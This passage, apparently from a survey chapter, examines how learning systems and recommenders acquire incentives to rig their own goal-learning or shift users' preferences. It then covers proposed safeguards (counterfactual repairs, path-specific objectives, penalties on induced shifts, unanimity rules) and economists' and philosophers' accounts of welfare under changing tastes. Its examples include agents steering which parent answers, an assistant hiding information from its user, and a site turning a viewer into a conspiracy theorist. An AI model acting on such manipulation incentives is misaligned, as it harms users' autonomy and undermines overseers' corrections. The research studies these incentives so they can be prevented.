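Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid. An agent could step north to collect money, worth 10 under the banker goal, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and every step cost 0.1. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it reached, and if it asked neither, its goal stayed an even mixture of the two goals. A repaired agent's goal was whichever one the mother would name, whether or not the agent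 asked her. The researchers treated her answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | Repaired agent | Standard agent, by its own goal | Standard agent, by the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent, all four pairs equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Always the same, banker or doctor equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

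When the mother is certain to say "banker", the repaired agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to the mother first, although it can predict her answer, because only hearing it makes the banker goal certain. When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them. Under its mixed goal, it gets half of 10 for the money, less 0.1 for the step, but the money is worth nothing by the correct goal. When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

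In two of the four cases, the standard agent's own score is higher than the repaired agent's, so a developer who compared only those scores would pick the wrong agent.

### The sealed envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the repair with an envelope that contains a reward function. If the developers tell a system to maximise the reward function that was put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can put in a goal of its own. The repair is to tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the system on. The system can still put in a message, but that message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

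This works for any learning process. The developer picks a default policy $\bar\pi$ and defines

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\bar\pi}, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

For each environment, this gives the goals that the original process would have learned if the system had followed the default. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. For a video site, the default might be to show films in random order, and the goal would be whatever the process would then have learned from the viewer's clicks.

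But nobody observes those clicks, so the site would have to estimate them from similar viewers who do get a random order or from a model of how people respond. It would also need a choice model to interpret them, because even when the order is random, a viewer may click on cliffhangers without valuing them.

### Ignoring effects that run through a person's tastes

Many systems take their reward directly from clicks or ratings, without a separate step for learning a goal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the same idea to the reward itself, and show that several earlier proposals, including the counterfactual repair, fit their framework. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

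A path-specific objective gives an action credit for its effects on reward, except those that pass through the delicate part. Let $Z_{\bar a}$ be the course that the delicate part would take after a default action $\bar a$. The system then scores an action $a$ by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the reward that $a$ would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have under the default.

Suppose that a month of nothing but comedies would raise a viewer's taste for comedy by 1.5 at the end of the month. If each session is scored by the viewer's current tastes, the site gets 0 per session that month instead of the 0.73 it would get from offering both films equally. Afterwards it gets 1.31 per session from an equal offer, so it makes up the loss within six weeks. Under a path-specific objective, the later sessions still count as 0.73, because they are scored by the tastes the viewer would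 have had without the month of comedies. The site never makes up the loss, so training does not favor this plan.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10 points but a person is blocking it, and the long way round earns 1. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river. If the score is calculated as if the person were still standing on the path, pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the robot takes the short path, since its calculation starts from where the person is. The objective gives it no reason to help them out. Similarly, a site that scored its choices as if tastes stayed at their present level would have no reason to convert Bob, but if it converted him by accident, it would serve the converted Bob.

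They also tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' study. They estimated how users' interests would otherwise develop in three ways: simulating a recommender that picks articles at random, assuming a simple rule for how interests drift, and holding interests fixed. All three slowed the change in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Krueger and colleagues' approach of moving learners between copies of the environment slowed the change at first but led to more of it in the end.

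None of these methods stopped the change, and even random articles changed users' interests. The objective removes the reward for changing people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, and say that stability is hard to prove. Path-specific effects are also difficult to measure. Without further assumptions, experiments can't identify effects that build up over several steps, so a developer has to rely on a simulation.

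The method also doesn't prevent a system from exploiting weaknesses that people already have. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who approved of it. They call this feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in values. A path-specific objective that protects values would not prevent most of that gaming.

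### Staying close to natural preference shifts

Tastes change without any recommender, and a safeguard that froze them would be a strange way to serve people. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider scoring each step by the preferences that the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

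Scoring by the preferences a person would have had if the system did nothing allows for someone who would have grown out of a phase, which scoring by initial preferences does not. But it fails the reluctant poet. He would have kept his ambition without the system, so the score still favours making him a poet who hates his life.

A stricter version keeps the score based on current preferences but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

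$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out almost everything else. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

A penalty is a compromise between these. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested one on simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving everyone towards those tastes. The baseline is a recommender that picks items at random, and the paper calls preference changes under it natural preference shifts. The penalised recommenders are scored on the usual engagement, on how well the same items suit the user's initial preferences, and on how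 well they suit the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. The three scores are added with equal weight.

| Judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
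| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had nearly no value, or negative value, when judged by users' original preferences or by those they would have developed without its influence. The penalty raised its total from 6.33 to 16.05. Because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that total, the increase shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence that users were better off. Engagement fell by 30%, a drop the paper calls slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The simulation was also built so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, which may not be true of real sites.

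On a real site nobody can look up a user's preferences, so the team repeated the experiment with a user model learned from recorded choices. Penalised training on this model still worked, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 without the penalty. The model was less accurate as an auditing tool. It still ranked the long-horizon recommender without a penalty below the penalised one, but it overestimated the total for this more manipulative system, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

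### Assistance games

The methods so far start with a system that could gain from influencing its goal and then remove that gain. In an assistance game, by contrast, a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows it, and the assistant has to infer it from the human's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's conclusions depend on how the human chooses actions as well as on the action it sees. For example, a person who picks a film to show the assistant what they like may pick differently from someone who just wants to watch something.

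In the standard game, the human's goal is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't change it, but it can still influence the evidence it learns from. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why an assistant that fully shares its user's goal might still hide information from the user.

One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to pass on something the assistant knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones will work with the user's other software. If the assistant can't speak to the user, its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work, because a user who knows about this policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can freely send the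 user any message, it never needs to hide anything for this reason.

Another reason is to find out what the user wants. Suppose the user cares a lot whether a computer has a graphics processor and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If neither computer on offer has a graphics processor, the user's choice reveals only the minor preference. An assistant that will later choose on the user's behalf can learn the major preference, and so choose better, by making one of the computers appear to have a graphics processor. This incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can communicate freely, or if the user is willing to pick a less preferred computer as a signal.

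The assistant may also hide information to prevent mistakes. Suppose a user who follows the logit rule has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, leaving the user to value it at its average of 4. With the summary, the user picks the better setting 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user nearly always picks the better setting when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The result depends on the logit rule, under which people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

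In simulations with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant did best by hiding more products when it had more information that the user lacked. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, so that the assistant made the choice. This may help the user, but it provides no evidence of what they prefer.

A fixed goal is also a large assumption. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one, and that an inferred reward function may stop applying once the AI changes the environment. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting the human's preference change from round to round, but it scores each round by the preference the human has in that round. If the assistant could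 affect later preferences, this would be the same rule that rewarded converting Bob.

### Who chooses the baseline

The counterfactual repair, the path-specific objective and the penalty all depend on a baseline, and critics can fairly say that no baseline is neutral. On Armstrong and colleagues' grid, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default policy was to walk to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, the repaired agent would have become a doctor whenever he said doctor and she said banker.

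In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that systems that structure interaction are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. They add that even asking people what they prefer helps form the preference. Even a random recommender isn't neutral. If nine in ten films in the catalogue are comedies, a random order shows mostly comedies, so whoever bought the films has chosen the baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) concede a similar point, using random recommendations only as a practical approximation of their ideal baseline, a user who can see and take in everything available.

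A baseline can be useful without being neutral. Once it is fixed, the system can't get more reward by pushing people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, even if the baseline favours comedy. Other people can also inspect the baseline and argue about it, which is much harder to do with a tendency that emerged in training. A developer can try several baselines. Farquhar and colleagues' three versions gave similar results, which is some evidence that the exact choice didn't matter much in that simulation.

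Choosing the baseline still gives power to whoever does it, much as pruning does in Bernheim and Rangel's method. If a site's operator could pick the baseline, they might pick last year's recommender, and any tastes that recommender had created would then count as natural. Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers should be more cautious about influence of any kind where inaction is especially hard to define.

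### Changes that people welcome

Another objection is that these safeguards treat all departures from the baseline as suspect. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies change preferences deliberately, for instance when schools teach fairness and tolerance or health campaigns discourage smoking. A penalty for leaving the baseline would apply to a good tutor's influence as well as a conspiracy site's.

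The 2024 paper offers a test that allows some influence. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

so every version of the person that the system could bring about must judge the policy at least as good as inaction. The system may then change someone if none of these versions objects. This protects Bob, because the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories. But it also stops the personal trainer from nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects just as strongly.

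Path-specific objectives are more permissive, because they don't penalise change. If someone watches a documentary about birds on a video site and takes up birdwatching, the site isn't penalised, but it has no incentive to aim for that change either. That seems about right for a video site, but it doesn't suit a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to change what people want. For them, somebody has to say which changes are good, and that may depend on how the changes come about.

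### Corrections while the system runs

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". People correct a system in response to what it does, so its actions affect which corrections they make and therefore which goal it ends up with. This problem is awkward because such corrections are also a safeguard, and Christiano and colleagues relied on them.

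The counterfactual repair removes the incentive to manipulate corrections, but it also weakens them. A system that pursues what people would have said if it had never been switched on can treat a correction as evidence of what they would have said. But if it concludes that they would not have made the correction in its absence, it can carry on regardless. People who want to be able to stop a system they have come to distrust would not accept this. The repair also requires developers to settle many details in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

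Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify. In the child's example, suppose the mother says banker with probability 0.51 and the father with probability 0.49. Asking the mother then yields 5.59 points on average and asking the father 5.41, so the child would still give up as much as 0.18 points to ask the mother. If the banker goal yielded 1,000 points instead of 10, the same difference in probability would be worth about 20 points. A nearly unriggable process is therefore safe only if none of the goals it might learn is much easier to satisfy than the others.

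## Can preferences before and after a change be compared to judge welfare?

Tutors and therapists are supposed to change what people want, so they need some way to tell whether those people end up better off. Economists faced this problem long before recommender systems existed. They judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but habits and advertising change those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this is why economists kept assuming for so long that tastes are fixed.

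Suppose a system can either leave someone alone or influence them, and influence would change their preferences. The scores below are made up.

| | By the old preferences | By the new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 5 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 9 |

Inaction is better by the old preferences (5 against 3), but influence is better by the new ones (9 against 2). If influence scored 6 instead of 3 by the old preferences, it would be better by both.

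Adding up the rows doesn't settle the matter because, as in Bob's case, nothing shows that a point in one column is worth the same as a point in the other. Influence gets 12 and inaction 7, but if we divide the new scores by 10, which leaves the new ranking unchanged, inaction wins by 5.2 to 3.9. The same problem affects the comparison of 5 with 9, which scores each outcome by the preferences the person would have if it happened. That comparison is appealing because it seems closest to how satisfied the person would actually be.

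### How economists have dealt with changing tastes

Harsanyi (1953), in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, took up the problem early. Fontaine (2010), in *The homeless observer*, describes John Harsanyi's approach in those years as centred on empathetic understanding, in which an observer imagines having another person's tastes as well as their circumstances. In the version that Harsanyi developed over the following decades, tastes have causes, such as upbringing and age, and the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Let $\phi$ stand for the causes and $U(x;\phi)$ for the satisfaction that anyone would get from outcome $x$ if those causes had shaped them. Influence is then an improvement if

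$$U(\text{influence};\phi_{\text{new}}) > U(\text{inaction};\phi_{\text{old}})$$

Judging whether the change made the person better off means comparing the old score of 5 with the new score of 9. The psychological laws are supposed to put both scores on one scale, but choices cannot reveal that scale. Adding 10 to every score under the old causes changes none of the person's choices, yet it raises the old score to 15 and reverses the result. An observer would need some other evidence of how satisfied people are.

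*A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, by Albert and Hahnel, quotes Robert Pollak, who wrote about changing tastes in the 1970s, distinguishing two kinds of preference. A conditional preference ranks goods for someone in a given situation, which includes what they have consumed in the past. An unconditional preference ranks combinations of goods and situations. Pollak held that welfare judgements require unconditional preferences, while shopping reveals only conditional ones. A viewer's clicks show which film they prefer with their present tastes, but the viewer never gets to choose between a life with those tastes and a life with others. Pollak warned that if tastes are malleable enough, the finding that markets give people what they want may only mean that "people come to want what they get".

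Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman, in *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), avoided comparing the columns. They judged advertising by the old tastes, then by the new ones, and looked for conclusions that hold either way. Consider a monopolist that sells $x$ units at price $p$, with a cost of $c$ per unit, and spends $A$ on advertising. A little more advertising changes its profit by

$$(p-c)\,dx + x\,dp - dA$$

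Suppose a company sells $x$ units at price $p$, with a unit cost of $c$, and spends $A$ on advertising. A small increase in advertising changes its profit by $(p-c)\,dx + x\,dp - dA$, which is zero at the most profitable level of advertising. By buyers' new tastes, total welfare changes by $(p-c)\,dx - dA$, because buyers value one more unit at $p$ and a price rise only moves money from them to the company. Since the change in profit is zero, the change in welfare equals $-x\,dp$. If advertising raises the price, the last pound spent on it therefore reduces welfare, even by the tastes it helped to create. If it also raises sales, the loss is greater by the old tastes, because buyers with those tastes would value the extra units at less than $p$.

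The argument shows that the monopolist advertises too much, but not that people would be better off with no advertising at all. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected in 1979 that holding tastes fixed leaves out any extra enjoyment buyers get because advertising made them like the product more. But counting that enjoyment requires the comparison between columns that Dixit and Norman were trying to avoid.

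### Reaching a new taste in small steps

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, tries to connect the old and new tastes by a path. Let $q(x)$ be the tastes of someone who has got used to consuming $x$. Preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if anyone who prefers $x$ to $y$ with the tastes $q(y)$ also prefers $x$ to $y$ with the tastes $q(x)$. In other words, getting used to something never makes people rank it lower against the alternatives. (Philosophers usually keep the term for people who have lowered their wishes to fit poor options.)

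Von Weizsäcker counts $y$ as better than $x$ if a person who starts with tastes adapted to $x$ can reach $y$ by an improving path. On such a path, consumption at each step is at least as good as at the previous one, judged by the person's current tastes, and the last step is strictly better. He proves that these judgements form a single complete ranking if preferences are adaptive and some further conditions hold.

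Without adaptive preferences, a series of changes can return someone to where they started, even though each change is an improvement by their tastes at the time. For example, someone who tires of whatever they have might want comedies after a month of documentaries, and documentaries after a month of comedies. According to von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, preferences that depend on past consumption rule out such cycles if and only if they are adaptive.

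Pollak objected to an earlier version of this rule, from 1971, with the case of a smoker, which Albert and Hahnel quote. A non-smoker would rather not smoke at all than smoke three packs a day, but would choose half a pack a day over nothing. Once used to half a pack, they would choose a whole one, and so on up to three. To put numbers on it, suppose someone who is used to $h$ packs a day gives $x$ packs a score of

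$$-(x-h-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$$

The non-smoker scores zero cigarettes a day at −0.25, half a pack at 0 and three packs at −6.25. After each step they want another half a pack, so six steps take them to three packs. These preferences are adaptive and each step is an improvement, so the rule ranks three packs a day above none. Pollak thought the smoker's willingness to take the small steps showed only that they did not understand how habits form.

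Von Weizsäcker's later work addresses this by explicitly assuming that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even if they know their preferences will change. This assumption, the improvement axiom, is plausible for someone whose income keeps rising, but much less so for a non-smoker who can foresee what the half-packs will lead to. The rule would also suit a video site that gradually changed its viewers' tastes, as long as they preferred each day's selection to the previous day's, even if they would have rejected the final selection at the start.

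Albert and Hahnel favour a test that Pollak had considered and rejected. It asks whether the person would accept the change if they took full account of how their present consumption affects their later tastes. Formally, the person ranks whole sequences of consumption $q_1, q_2, \dots$ by

$$W\big[U(q_1,q_0),\,U(q_2,q_1),\,\dots\big]$$

where each $U$ depends on the previous period's consumption as well as the present one's. Pollak thought it inconsistent to describe people as blind to their own habits and then judge their welfare as if they could foresee them. Albert and Hahnel reply that welfare economics has traditionally studied how rational people would behave, which may differ from how people actually behave. The test would protect a far-sighted non-smoker. But $W$ has to combine scores that the person gives with different tastes, and if it simply adds them up, it becomes the scoring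 by current preferences under which it paid to make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues' test for acceptable influence needs no common scale. It is a unanimity rule that requires every version of the person the system could bring about to rate a policy at least as good as inaction. In the original table, influence fails because it scores 3 under the old preferences, while inaction scores 5. If influence scored 6 instead, it would pass.

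In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Over three steps, the original Bob scores inaction at 30, and each conspiracy theory he sees turns a +10 into a −100. A policy that shows him $k$ of them on average therefore scores $30 - 110k$ by his original preferences, which is below 30 for any $k$ above zero. The converted Bob would rate three conspiracy theories at 300 and inaction at −300, but the rule rejects any policy that even one version of Bob rates below inaction. No version of Bob can block inaction, which passes automatically because the rule compares it with itself.

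The rule permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would be glad of either career after entering it, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the rule allows both kinds of persuasion. They add a condition that excludes a policy if another acceptable policy is at least as good by every version's standards and better by at least one version's. This rules out inaction but leaves the choice between the two careers open.

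Unanimity can also conflict with satisfaction. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0 under the original preferences, while under the changed preferences they score 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by the same margin. But a system that scores each step by current preferences will influence the person, because influence earns 20 per step once the preferences have changed, while inaction earns only 5 per step under the original ones. Someone who cares most about satisfaction might approve. Carroll and colleagues would respect what both versions want, which seems right if the scores measure what people want the system to do. It is less clear if the scores measure how happy people are.

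A system that can bring about more preferences leaves fewer policies that pass. Return to the table with the 6 in it, where both sets of preferences favour influence, and suppose that a more persuasive system could also induce a third set, which rates inaction 8 and influence 4. Influence now fails, even if the system would never induce the third set. Each extra set of preferences adds a condition, so it can only remove policies from those that passed before. (A more capable system may also have new policies available, and some of those could pass.)

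An advantage of using this as a safeguard is that it restricts the most persuasive systems most. But it is an odd account of welfare, because whether an exercise programme is good for someone would depend on what a system could make them want, including things they will never want.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

A nudge changes the choice environment to steer people without taking options away, for instance by making one option the default. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein write that the aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase does not specify whether choosers make this judgement before or after the nudge. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein answers by separating three kinds of case.

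Many people have a clear preference beforehand, and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Other people want to resist a temptation but cannot. Ted smokes and wishes he could quit, and he does when the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Both men approve of their nudges beforehand and afterward, so the standard is easy to apply.

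The third kind is harder, because people's preferences come from the nudge. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If she had been enrolled in an expensive plan with wide cover, she would have preferred that one. Thomas has a serious illness and cannot decide whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor dwells on what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor dwells on what he could lose by going ahead, and either way he thinks he has chosen well.

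Sunstein accepts that the standard does not give a single answer for Mary or Thomas, and that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis" of which outcome is better for them. He also suggests looking at what informed people choose when they have to decide actively. But he argues that the standard still constrains whoever designs the choice. For example, when an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, Gretchen starts eating them and likes them. If she had disliked them, the nudge would have failed the standard.

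The economist Robert Sugden, whose criticism of *Nudge* had prompted Sunstein's article, replied that this misdescribes what happened to Thomas. On Sugden's account, Thomas's preference depends on the context, and the doctor chose the context rather than giving him a new preference. If Thomas read a medical website that stressed the risks shortly before the operation, he might wish he had refused. His approval therefore lasts only as long as the doctor's framing does. Since his judgement varies with the context, it cannot be used to determine which context he should choose in.

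Thaler and Sunstein could appeal to Thomas's latent preference, which is what he would choose with full information and no psychological errors. Sugden thinks there is no good psychological reason to believe that people have such preferences. Correcting errors may not help in Thomas's case anyway, because both of the doctor's descriptions could be accurate.

The two also disagree about how common Ted's situation is. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that even a very minor issue would count, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a news report about a betting firm whose 2.7 million online users could press a button to lock themselves out of their accounts. About 3,000 did so each week,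 or roughly one in 900, although many of the others may not have had a gambling problem.

Sunstein is right that requiring approval afterwards rules out some nudges, but it rules out fewer when the designer is better able to make people like the result. A cafeteria can do little to make Gretchen enjoy a bad salad. A system that talks to Thomas every day can keep influencing how he sees the choice it steered him to, so he might never come across the opposing website. A system that is better at producing approval can therefore do more and still pass this test. The unanimity rule, by contrast, becomes stricter as a system gains power over preferences.

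### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers have asked the same question about a single life, where preferences can change without anyone else influencing them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Someone who wants to watch a comedy tonight usually wants it only if they will still feel like it tonight. A young man who longs to be a poet may want to write poems for the rest of his life, whether or not he still cares about poetry at sixty. If welfare consisted of satisfying desires and all times counted equally, his early ambition would give him a reason to write at sixty even if he no longer wanted to.

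Parfit expected most people to reject that conclusion, and used such cases to question whether reasons should be neutral between times. He thought it more defensible to say that people's reasons depend on what they want now, provided that they know the facts, think clearly and want nothing irrational. On this view, a choice made before any change should be based on the first column of the table, where inaction ranks highest.

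The rule's result depends on when it is applied, because "now" refers to a different time each day. The day after the system has changed the person, the rule uses the second column and supports what the system did. Parfit adds a moral limit, that people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. This limit helps with the smoker, whose later self gets ill, but helps less with Bob, whose later self is delighted.

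Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), considers someone who would prefer being single if they married, and would prefer being married if they stayed single. The preferences they would have after choosing cannot settle the choice, because each option would make them prefer the other. Bykvist argues that they should compare how they would feel about each life while leading it, and disregard how they would feel about a life they never lead. On this view, if marriage would leave them mildly restless and staying single would make them miserable, they should marry.

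In the table, Bykvist's rule compares the 5 with the 9 and recommends influence, so it needs the common scale that Harsanyi was looking for. The rule also conflicts with unanimity in the example where inaction and influence score 5 and 0 by the original preferences, and 25 and 20 by the changed ones. If these scores measure how people feel about each life, the rule compares 5 with 20 and recommends influence, although both versions of the person prefer inaction. Bykvist could reply that each version's opinion should count only for the life that version leads. That is easier to accept when people choose for themselves than when a company chooses for them.

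Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group that has to decide together. An outcome's value is a weighted average of the scores that these selves would give it. If the system does nothing, every self has the old preferences and the average is 5. If it influences the person, and the selves with the old preferences have a total weight of $w$, the average is

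$$3w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 6w$$

Influence is then better if $w$ is below two-thirds. Pettigrew lets people largely choose their own weights, which is reasonable for someone planning their own life. But a system that acts for someone else needs specific weights, and obvious choices can have strange effects. If every year of an 80-year life counts equally, changing someone at 20 gives $w = 0.25$ and a value of 7.5, while changing them at 60 gives $w = 0.75$ and a value of 4.5. The same influence is good for the younger person and bad for the older one, so a company could more easily justify changing the tastes of children than those of older people. Pettigrew's approach could give less weight to selves whose preferences came from manipulation, but those selves can't be identified from the scores alone.

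## Does it matter how a preference was formed?

Four people have each come to want something new. A tutor got a pupil who hated maths to enjoy it, and a therapist helped a withdrawn client want company. An advertiser made a man who had never cared about watches want an expensive one, and a video feed shifted a viewer's preference from documentaries to comedies. All four now have what they want and are pleased with it, so their scores before and after the change could be identical. Yet most people would think better of the tutor and the therapist than of the advertiser, and many would be unsure about the feed.

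A welfare criterion can support those judgements only if it uses more information than the scores. It could discount preferences that rest on mistakes, that people wish they didn't have, or that developed in the wrong way.

### What people would want without mistakes

Behavioural economists, who study how people's decisions depart from the standard theory of rational choice, mostly look for mistakes. They usually argue from three premises: satisfying a preference makes someone better off unless the preference rests on a mistake; mistakes explain inconsistent choices; and without mistakes, a person would have a single consistent set of preferences, which an economist can reconstruct. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this reconstruction preference purification and doubt the last two premises.

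In one of their examples, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money. Psychologists can explain the gap by the fact that losing something feels worse than gaining it feels good. But we can't tell from this explanation whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

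Thaler and Sunstein consider what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues apply this to a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has all four advantages but is otherwise like Joe. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he cannot work out from these facts how much enjoyment his health is worth. He also feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front. If his reasoning does not settle the choice, he can follow that inclination without error, so his choices can depend on the layout of the counter, as Joe's do.

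Infante and colleagues argue that to rule this out, economists have to imagine an inner rational agent with a complete ranking, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts it. They know of no psychological theory that supports this picture. There is little support even in the theory some economists might cite, that people have a fast, automatic system of thought and a slow, reflective one. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help the fast one with difficult problems, so there is little reason to expect it to have a full set of consistent preferences.

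Hausman, who defends purification, replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. Her own attitudes show that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational. This is a good answer in her case because her attitudes agree. Joe's attitudes don't settle whether cake or fruit is better, so they give an economist nothing to reconstruct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise, but Sugden has since maintained that most of behavioural welfare economics does assume an inner agent.

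Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, keeps the idea that choices can be mistaken but doesn't assume that people have a complete set of true preferences. In one example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. Offered a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears, she picks the yellow one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. She makes no mistake in ranking the fruit, which Bernheim calls a direct judgement because it concerns what she ultimately cares about. Her mistake is in her indirect judgement about the boxes. On this view, economists should set a choice aside only if it rests on such a misunderstanding and the person would otherwise have chosen differently.

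If the remaining choices still conflict, Bernheim accepts the ambiguity. Suppose someone values a mug at $3.12 in one setting and $7.12 in another, and understands the options in both. Bernheim then concludes only that owning the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to them.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends this approach by asking what purified preferences could be. If they are in people's minds, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, someone who already knew everything in the library might not want to read, but this is no reason to keep books from anyone else.

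Thoma's solution starts from people's actual desires about the features of their options, such as how food tastes and what it costs. A preference is mistaken if sound reasoning from those desires would have led to a different one. When the desires are too vague to settle a choice, as Joe's are, inconsistent choices are evidence that neither option is clearly better for the person. This supports Bernheim and Rangel's criterion without assuming an inner agent. Thoma still worries that correcting people's choice of means is a kind of paternalism. If we let people pursue ends that are bad for them, it isn't obvious why we should stop them choosing bad means.

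The approach has a larger gap for systems that change desires. It discounts the man's preference for the watch if the advertiser falsely told him it was waterproof, but not if an honest advert made watches seem glamorous. It gives no grounds for objecting to the feed either, since the viewer knows what comedies are like and enjoys them. Bernheim sees no objective basis for overruling a direct judgement. But if people's basic desires are the standard, a system that changes those desires also changes the standard it has to meet.

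### Preferences about preferences

People also have attitudes towards their own desires. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to take it. Frankfurt called this a second-order desire and used it to explain free will. The economist David George applied the idea to markets in *Preference Pollution* (2001). A company that makes people want cigarettes profits from the sales, but doesn't pay for the harm of giving them a desire they would rather not have. George argued that markets therefore produce too many unwanted desires, much as they produce too much pollution.

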